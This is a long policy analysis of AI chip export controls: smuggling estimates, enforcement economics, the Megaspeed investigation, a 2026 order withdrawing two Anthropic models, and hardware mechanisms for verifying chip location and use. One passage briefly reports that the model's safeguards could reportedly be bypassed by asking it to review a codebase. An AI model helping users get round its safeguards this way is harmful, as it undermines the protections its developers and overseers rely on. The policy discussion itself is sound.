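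Documented sales give a minimum for the number of chips reaching China. The Financial Times used contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025. It found servers with eight B200 chips on sale for about $490,000. If the whole $1 billion was spent on such servers, buyers got about 16,000 chips, or 37,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, about 150,000 H100-equivalents would reach China in a year, which is consistent with Epoch AI's range.

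Trade statistics can be a misleading measure of chip smuggling. Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to Singapore in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but sent less than 2% of its shipments there. Many companies pay from Singapore and have the chips delivered elsewhere, so treating the difference as smuggling would greatly exaggerate the amount smuggled.

Smugglers generally hide the real buyer behind other companies, describe the goods falsely, or ship the goods through a third country. Customs officers know these old methods from weapons and drug smuggling. AI chips are unusual mainly because they are worth so much for their size.

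### Inspectors and prosecutors

The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for this task. Its budget was $191 million in 2024, and in 2025 a single officer abroad was responsible for checks across Southeast Asia and Australasia. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which is less than Nvidia's daily revenue, and Avellar and Grunewald do not expect it to be enough.

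Inspectors can detect large diversions by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who looks for 30 chips picked at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one gone (1 − 0.9^30). Small thefts are hard to find this way. If only 100 chips are missing, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of revealing a loss. In both cases, the inspector must know which chips should be there. The bureau's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer over the years, and most buyers do not have to keep an up-to-date inventory.

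Inspectors also have to make sure that the machines are real. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the men set up non-working replicas in place of servers already sent there, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check visitors' and hosts' credentials and to test whether equipment runs.

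They consider visits effective but too expensive for routine use. Video tours cost less but are easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing video. Another idea is to ask a buyer at short notice to send back a few chips chosen at random. Outside auditors could do much of this work, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them. Chips that report their own location would make some visits unnecessary.

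In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The departments also reported an eighteen-fold increase in penalties compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export-control cases, and a few large settlements can account for much of the increase. For example, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC, a case that involved no smuggled AI chips.

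### The Megaspeed investigation

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. According to the Commerce and Justice Departments, Commerce began investigating possible diversion in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

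*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays another account, from the New York Times, that Commerce's inquiry stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. House Democrats demanded records that might show which account is right. Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in 2025 and that outside lawyers are leading an internal investigation (PBS News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026).

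Nvidia argues that nobody formally warned it about Megaspeed. The company was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia had not received an "is informed" letter, which the bureau uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, points out that this defence is also a criticism of the Commerce Department, which had suspected Megaspeed for about a year before Nvidia stopped selling. Investigators can have good reasons to keep a suspicion secret, since a warning to the seller may reach the suspect, but the longer they wait, the more chips can be shipped.

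The law also makes it risky for a seller to know what buyers plan to do with its chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia is not responsible for resold chips unless it had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert them. A seller that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers, but it is hard to prove that a company chose not to find out. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told House investigators on 1 December 2026 that he could not recall or did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought or what checks Nvidia had made, according to the committee's Republican majority.

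Huang said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up there, but not that they came through Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) notes that public records had not established illegal diversion by that date. Renting chips in Singapore to Chinese customers would have differed from shipping them to China, because the bureau had long advised that remote access was not an export. The November rule treats some past rentals more strictly, an interpretation that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

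Huang resigned over the affair in November, but Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated him. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A government that relies on intermediaries because it has few inspectors cannot easily provide such oversight, but it can make it less profitable for sellers to stay ignorant, for example by requiring them to keep records of their checks.

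### How likely detection has to be

American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export. Suppose a reseller can make a $30 million profit by sending $100 million of chips to a forbidden buyer, and the fine is the maximum, $200 million. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of having to pay it is above 15%.

A reseller is less likely to pay a fine than to be noticed. If investigators notice half of all such sales, prosecutors prove half of those cases and the government collects 60% of the fines, the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $200 million, or $30 million, and the reseller breaks even. If the reseller has only $20 million in assets and its owners have already moved the profit elsewhere, they gain $10 million even when the authorities catch every sale. This is Shavell's problem of the party that cannot pay. Prison sentences, which can reach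 20 years, partly solve it for people whom the United States can arrest.

Losing access to chips can also be a penalty. If the reseller expects another $50 million in profit from lawful sales, banning chip sales to it raises the cost of getting caught to $250 million and lowers the chance of detection needed to deter smuggling to 12%. Repeated smuggling also increases the risk of getting caught. If each shipment has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that investigators discover at least one of four is over 18%. If the records from one shipment then let prosecutors prove all four, the fourth shipment isn't worth the risk to the smuggler.

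Nobody knows how likely smugglers are to be caught. Epoch AI's estimates imply that they moved chips worth between $10 billion and $54 billion at the H100's launch price. If the cases brought so far cover $3 billion (the departments say only "billions"), prosecutors have brought charges over between 6% and 30% of the trade. The chance of being caught could therefore be above or below 15%.

Informers may be the cheapest way to raise the chance of catching violators, because employees often know what an inspector would take months to discover. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give informers 10% to 30% of the fine, or at least $20 million on a fine of $200 million.

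### Withdrawing two finished models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models instead of chips. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody and kept its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

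No control on compute could have singled out those two models, because cutting off Anthropic's chips would also have stopped its other models and its safety research. But the order was much less precise about people. It applied to foreigners, yet Americans lost access too because Anthropic had to be sure of complying at once. If the company had already verified its users' nationality, it might have kept serving some of them, but that would have required collecting identity documents from a great many people who used the models only for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

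To name a model, a government needs to know far more than how many operations went into it, including what the model can do, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard Fable's safeguards could be bypassed by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

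If Anthropic's account is right, officials had evidence that the safeguards were imperfect but not that the model added much risk. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known something it did not share. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through an open legal process based on technical facts.

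The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let some American companies use Mythos again, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models were already off the market when the review took place. Testing before release had not prevented their withdrawal, although the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks.

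The order could take effect within hours because users reached the models through services that Anthropic could switch off. It would not have worked on a model with published weights.

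## Building enforcement into the chip

A cloud company can cut off a customer, but a company that sells chips usually loses control of them on delivery. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip, could restore some of that control by reporting where the chip is or what it does, or by restricting its use. The rule then applies to whoever owns the chip.

Such a rule could be much narrower than an embargo. A government that knew where chips were and how many worked together would have less reason to refuse them to a whole country. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution that officials might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing controls on an adversary. They find it more plausible that hardware could keep controls from spreading to countries that are neither adversaries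 nor close allies. If a Malaysian data centre could prove every week that its chips were still there, the United States would have a weaker case for requiring a licence for them.

### Keys and signatures

Most of these mechanisms depend on digital signatures. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip and publishes a matching public key. The chip signs messages with its private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message, but cannot work out the private key. The checker includes a new random number in every request so nobody can reuse an old answer.

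Nvidia's H100 already has keys that let it sign reports about the software it is running. But a signature only proves that the signer had the key, so somebody who copies the key out of a chip can sign reports in its place.

### Finding a chip by its reply time

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place (a "landmark") sends it a random number and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

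The chip also needs time to sign, and network equipment adds more delay. If these delays take up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 km, but the landmark measures only the total time, which is consistent with any distance up to 1,500 km. The delays therefore widen the area where the chip could be. They cannot make a distant chip appear near, because the round trip to a chip 3,000 km away takes at least 20 milliseconds even if the chip signs instantly.

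Owners can still delay a chip's replies to hide its location. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is somewhere forbidden, so a rule has to require a fast reply from an approved place. Regulators should also be careful with the 1,000 km figure. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could shorten the delay with private cables and faster connections. For example, microwave links carry signals through air at almost the speed of light, so a chip 1,400 km away could reply in under 10 milliseconds.

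Whether locating a chip to within 1,500 km is precise enough depends on where the chip is. A landmark in Singapore could rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark in under a millisecond to show that it is not in China.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested location checks on rented chips without help from the manufacturer. They first timed signals from a machine in Sofia to 30 public servers. The smallest circle they could draw had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of 11 false locations but not Reykjavik. They got a more precise result for a B200 chip by timing signals to it from 168 probes around the world. The round trip from the nearest probe took 0.79 milliseconds. The measurements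 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. For an older chip, farther from the nearest probe, the error was up to 270 km. The tests did not measure how well the checks resist an owner who cheats.

A determined cheater could copy a chip's private key into a decoy near the landmark and then move the real chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of stored keys. A program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. The landmark also sends a random number that changes the race, so an old result cannot be reused. In a test of 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when it could use the better of two runs.

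However, each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious problem for a location check. If the running time varied by only 1%, or 29 milliseconds, a smuggler could hide a move of more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age or heat up, or that an attacker can't simulate them.

Location checks are cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software in the chip would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But the checks can't locate chips in a crate or a warehouse, and a chip that stops replying may have broken. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs each year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year and could claim that a few hundred smuggled chips had failed, though an inspector could ask to see the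 broken ones.

### Licences that expire

A chip could also come with an allowance of operations and stop working, or slow down, when it has used them up. To renew the allowance, the chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to a licensing authority. The authority signs a message containing that number and a new allowance. The chip checks the signature with a public key built permanently into it, then adds the new allowance. Specialists call this offline licensing because the chip does not need an internet connection.

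A licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations would let an H100 run at peak speed for 30 days, or at 30% of peak speed for 100 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one scheme in which performance falls to 1% when the licence expires, which would leave a smuggler's customer with a nearly useless chip. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which shows that such locks can work commercially. However, a foreign government would be a much stronger attacker than a customer trying to avoid a fee.

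An attacker might try to disable the part of the chip that checks licences. James Petrie, who has published a detailed circuit design, therefore proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop a different piece of essential circuitry. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up only 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. But the authority's private key could be a weaker point. Anyone who stole it could issue licences for every chip, and nobody could change the matching public key inside chips already sold. Honest owners would also lose their computing power if the authority closed or refused to answer.

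### Limits on connecting many chips

A government could limit how many chips can work together, which would hinder large training runs without affecting small users. In the simplest design, the manufacturer assigns chips to a fixed group, or pod. The chips exchange data at full speed within the pod and very slowly with anything outside it. In a more flexible design, chips use digital signatures to identify each other before they connect, and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed to connect.

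*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a proposal to limit communication outside the pod to less than one gigabyte a second. Suppose two pods train a model with 500 billion weights together and have to exchange an update of two bytes per weight, or 1,000 gigabytes, after every ten-second training step. If each pod's outside connection carries one gigabyte a second, each exchange takes almost 17 minutes, and the pods spend 99% of their time waiting.

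The limit is much less effective against training methods that need less communication. If the pods exchange updates only every 500 steps, waiting adds just 20% to the training time. Start-ups have already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker might need to break into only a few chips and use them as bridges between pods. Honest operators also need a secure way to replace chips that fail in a pod.

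### Signed records of work

A meter inside the chip could count operations and sign the total. A regulator would add up the totals from all the chips in a training run and compare the sum with a legal threshold, without seeing the developer's code or data. The H100 already has similar counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who can alter the chip's built-in software might be able to falsify them. A stronger design puts a separate processor between the chip and the outside world, in a sealed case that destroys the processor's secrets if somebody opens the case. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip down.

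Regulators could also use records to check what a training run involved. The developer would save the model's weights at intervals and give the regulator a hash of each copy. A hash is a short number calculated from a file that doesn't reveal the file's contents but would almost certainly change if the file did. An inspector could later choose one interval, repeat that part of the training on a trusted machine and check that the result matches the next saved copy. This would expose a developer who had lied about the data or method used in that interval.

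Software that classifies computing work by its power use and network traffic recognised AI training 95% of the time in one set of tests across ten types of model. However, researchers have not systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Signed records cover only the chips that a developer declares, so a company could report 5,000 chips honestly and do the rest of its training on another 5,000 that it does not declare.

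### Approval by several parties

A licence for a large training run could require signatures from several governments or auditors. The developer would describe the run, each party would decide whether to sign, and the chips would start the run only after receiving enough valid signatures. Some nuclear weapons have locks that similarly require more than one person to release them.

Requiring more signatures makes the system harder to attack but blocks more runs. If five governments each independently reject 10% of runs and all five must sign, only 59% of runs go ahead. If any three signatures are enough, 99% go ahead, but an attacker needs to steal only three keys. Requiring everyone's signature also gives each government a veto over its competitors' research. To use that veto sensibly, a government would need details of the run that the developer might not want a rival to see.

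No prototype exists, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and nobody has decided what should happen if one party does not reply. The chips would also need to detect when they are part of a large run, which requires reliable meters or connection limits.

### How soon each mechanism could be ready

| Mechanism | What existed by late 2026 | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Nvidia's monitoring software; tests on a few rented chips | About a year for a basic system; more research to resist physical attack |
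| Signed records | Counters and signing keys in the H100 | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licences | Commercial locks on processor features; circuit designs for AI chips | Needs research and development |
| Connection limits | Fast links within groups of chips, but no enforced limit outside them | Speculative if built into chips |
| Approval by several parties | Concepts only | Speculative |

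The ratings come mainly from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and the estimate of a year comes from Avellar and Grunewald. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines reply times with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about one in 200 of the world's AI chips.

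Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from China but not two data centres in the same city.

Changes to the chip itself take far longer. One estimate for a full set of on-chip mechanisms is 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips have them. If work started in January 2027, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a security module placed beside the chip could be a faster way to add location checks. The module might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.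 But somebody has to find a chip before fitting a module to it, and smuggled chips are the hardest to find.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. According to the text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that helps reveal illegal diversion of covered chips sent abroad.

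Despite the bill's name, this mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could choose location signals, inspections or statements from companies. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text mentions only "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for. The word allows surprise visits but does not require them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing. Still, Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds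 makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The annual defence bill then included language from the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported on 9 December. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but the annual defence bill almost always becomes law.

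### The dispute over remote shut-off

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, pointing to American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Days later, its chief security officer argued in an article that chips should never have a remote "kill switch" because hackers and hostile governments could exploit it. The officer cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which a researcher soon found a flaw.

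The concern about remote shut-off is reasonable, even though China has an obvious interest in keeping American controls weak. If the US government could disable chips anywhere, hospitals, banks and armies abroad would depend on its goodwill. India or France could object for the same reason. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes politics, rather than technology, as the main obstacle to remote shut-off. A shut-off feature would also give foreign buyers a new reason to choose Huawei.

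Security researchers worry that owners will defeat the mechanisms and that outsiders will turn them against owners. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, was supposed to keep data safe even from the computer's owner, but researchers broke it repeatedly. In October 2025 another group showed it could extract signing keys from newer Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design its protections to withstand advanced physical attacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved, and warns that a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

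Supporters of hardware controls respond that many designs need no shut-off mechanism. If a chip only signs replies to a landmark server that checks its location, a hacker cannot use that function to disable it. The replies would still reveal customers' locations, so governments would need rules on who may see the data. A smuggled chip would also keep working, but investigators could tell from a missing reply which buyer to question, something they often cannot do now.

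For mechanisms that do restrict chips, supporters suggest publishing the security designs so that buyers can inspect them, slowing an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it, and requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware need not be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that work this way. Such traces help only where inspectors can examine the chips, so they would not reveal tampering with a smuggled chip in a hidden data centre.

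Location checks that only report where a chip is seem worth adopting now, since they cost little and don't add a way to turn the chip off. The case for remote shut-off is much weaker while attackers can extract a chip's cryptographic keys cheaply, because the most capable smugglers could evade it and ordinary owners would bear its risks.

### Promises between governments

If governments agreed on international caps, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Chips could soon help verify that declared chips remain in a particular country. With several more years of research, they might also verify that those chips had performed no more than a certain number of operations, had not joined a larger cluster, or had run an agreed safety test. They could not verify that a government had no undeclared chips.

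Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider undeclared chips the weakest point of agreements to control AI chips. They divide enforcement into controlling the use of monitored chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. Inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort, and governments can track new chips because so few factories make them. Hidden chips are harder to find when less compute is needed to break the agreement. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search by governments would find more.

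Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 30% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in four days and 10^26 in about 13 months. An agreement with a high cap could still work for a while despite some hidden sites of that size, but under a low cap governments would need sales records, informers and inspections to find them. If governments tracked every new chip, the number of hidden chips would at least stop growing, and the existing ones would gradually wear out.

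## The costs of early control and the designs that reduce them

Early controls usually burden many people in order to stop a few, because nobody yet knows who the few are. For example, inspectors who search for hidden chips will also visit many lawful data centres. Some of this burden shows up in company accounts, but some of it, such as discoveries that are never made, is not recorded anywhere.

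### Blocked work and lost benefits

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by their theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to keep American manufacturers competitive, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis of how laws should identify the most advanced AI models. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a weapon under the export rules. The unit of measurement later became obsolete, and for several years the controls achieved little.

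Early control can also do harm when companies refuse lawful business to be safe. In 2015 a Californian bank that handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the transfer companies' accounts after regulators found fault with its checks on customers. Cloud companies that fear fines might also turn away lawful customers. Sastry and colleagues add that identity checks on large customers could eventually cover much of the AI industry as ordinary companies use more compute.

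Drug regulators have long struggled with the hidden losses caused by delay. People harmed by an approved drug can be identified and can sue, but patients seldom learn that a delayed drug could have helped them. The US Food and Drug Administration first approved a beta-blocker for high blood pressure in 1976, years after British doctors had begun prescribing such drugs for it. Researchers could study that delay by comparing the US with Britain. No such comparison is possible for an AI model that no country has built, so nobody can identify the patients it would have helped.

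### Information in more hands

A regulator that collects sensitive information about AI development creates another place to steal it from. Rivals can use a report on training compute to work out how much it would cost to match a model. Sastry and colleagues point out that only a few of a developer's employees may know some of the details regulators want, and that cloud companies often keep the location and capacity of their data centres private. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to replace hundreds of computers in 2006 after hackers attacked it through Chinese servers, and in 2023 hackers broke into the commerce secretary's email.

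A provider's reports could also expose its customers' secrets. A newspaper might rent chips to search a huge set of leaked documents, and the provider's report could alert officials to the investigation before publication.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest that monitoring software on chips should record only a few things, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether training has crossed a threshold. Recording whether training has crossed a threshold is much safer, since spies would most want the weights. They also expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI demanded help unlocking an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before a court could decide, so the case did not settle how far the government can make a company defeat its own security.

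### Power over who may build AI

The argument about concentrated power is most persuasive when it starts from premises that supporters of compute governance accept. If compute largely determines who can build the most capable AI, and such AI will do much of the world's research, work and fighting, then an office that allocates compute would decide who gets the most important resource of its time. The importance of compute therefore strengthens the case for such an office, but also makes the office more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

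The office would also be hard to oversee. Its officials would need discretion, because fixed thresholds go out of date, and some secrecy, because published details would help rivals. Both would make favouritism easier to hide. A later government would inherit the registers and licences and could use them against companies that had criticised it. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

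American officials already have some of this discretion. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". ARI, an advocacy group, wants stronger federal rules on AI, so it isn't objecting to regulation as such.

Large companies could also capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to America's interstate airline market for forty years. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. An AI licensing office would depend heavily on the leading developers for expertise, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Even without capture, rules can favour the biggest companies, since compliance costs of $5 million a year are 0.5%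 of a $1 billion research budget but half of a $10 million one.

A common reply is that compute thresholds spare small firms, which CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes as an advantage for competition. Mowshowitz similarly argues that California's AB 1 and SB 27 would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage by restricting only the largest developers. Supporters can add that a few private companies already control most frontier AI, and that public grants spread compute more widely.

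These replies work well for reporting duties and caps that bind only the leaders, but much less well for licences, national quotas and remote shut-off, where an official decides case by case who may proceed. Exempting small American firms also does little for foreign ones. Bernabei and colleagues cite a French government commission that complained that President Biden's 2023 order on AI strengthened American dominance by slowing foreign developers.

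### Telling success from needless restriction

Before the year 2000, American companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion repairing software that might misread the new date. Very little went wrong, perhaps because the repairs worked or because most of them were unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was wasted. But those countries used fewer vulnerable systems and could copy repairs that others had paid for.

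A control on compute creates the same puzzle. In the earlier invented example, a precaution cuts a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the precaution does nothing and 95% if it works, so such a decade favours the precaution by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 600 years without a catastrophe. A decade without one is equally weak evidence that the danger was imaginary.

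Mistakes in early rules are hard to correct because supporters can credit a rule for each year without harm, while opponents can say that no harm would have occurred anyway. The agency that administers the rule usually has better information than either side, but it also has good reasons to want the rule to continue.

Better evidence comes from places that did not adopt the rule. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an American drug reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed it, which showed that Kelsey had been right. Comparisons between countries are less useful for AI, because a pathogen designed with AI in a country without controls would cross borders.

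Regulators can also measure danger before a disaster happens. Evaluators can give half of a group of novices access to a model and the other half only ordinary internet access, then compare how far each half gets on a harmless task that stands in for making a pathogen. If the model makes no difference, that is evidence against restricting it. Even if careful tests of 40 models above a threshold found no dangerous ones, the sample would be too small to rule out a true rate as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

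Testing some models below the threshold is just as important, because otherwise nobody learns which dangerous models the threshold misses. In the earlier example of 200 training runs, 160 fall below the threshold and two of those are dangerous. Testing 40 of those 160 at random, with a test that always detects danger, would have a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two.

Most compute controls only delay a capability, so people eventually see what happens when it is widely available. If a government has published its predictions in advance, outsiders can compare them with events. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a predicted harm may not appear if people used the delay to build defences.

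### Five safeguards and how far the law meets them

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards for compute governance. The first is to exclude small-scale computing and non-AI chips from regulation. This is feasible because few chips need to be covered. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. The European and Californian laws meet this safeguard comfortably. US export controls mostly do, although Nvidia stopped selling its RTX 4090 gaming card in China after the October 2023 rule and released a slightly slower version. The proposed treaty that would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s fits the safeguard poorly, since many university departments own more than that.

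The second safeguard is privacy. Identity checks can be limited to direct buyers of large amounts of compute, and providers can use billing records they already keep. Sastry and colleagues also hope for technology that would let a regulator check whether a computation followed the rules without learning anything else about it. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent in "information barriers", devices that confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing its design. The law has relied more on promises of confidentiality than on such technology. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the EU AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information. SB 27's monthly reports on capabilities and compute would help the public judge the cap, but they would also help competitors, including Chinese ones.

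Current laws do less well on the third safeguard, which is to reserve controls for harms that need prevention. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. No payment makes up for deaths, but the largest developers could easily pay $1 billion, so the financial part of the definition includes harms that liability could handle. This matters little while the duties are light. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for not requiring companies to reduce catastrophic risks they find in models already in use. Refusing chips to a whole country fits this safeguard worst, because it stops cancer research along with weapons research.

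Fourth, governments should review controls at least once a year and be as ready to loosen them as to tighten them. US law on dangerous pathogens requires a review of the controlled list at least every two years. Sastry and colleagues suggest this as a model. SB 27 would be much better, with reviews every three months. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make those changes.

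Reviews can become a formality. An expiry date would be stronger because somebody would have to argue for renewing the rule. Another option, described in *Legal Considerations*, is to define frontier models partly by how little regulators know about them. American chemicals law works somewhat like this, since it treats a substance as new until officials add it to a list. A model would leave the category once regulators understood it, but somebody would still have to decide when that was.

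The last safeguard is legal protection: limits on what regulators may demand, public comment, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors, published reports and the right to go to court. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. US export controls are the most forceful controls on compute now in use, but their legal protections are weak. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, which is why the remote-access rule could take effect in November 2026 before anyone had commented on it.

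The White House is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. To address fears of capture, an article in Lawfare proposes letting developers appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such appeals would protect developers from unfair treatment better than they would protect the public from lenient rules, because nobody in the industry would challenge a rule for being too lenient.

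### Testing the models that a threshold flags

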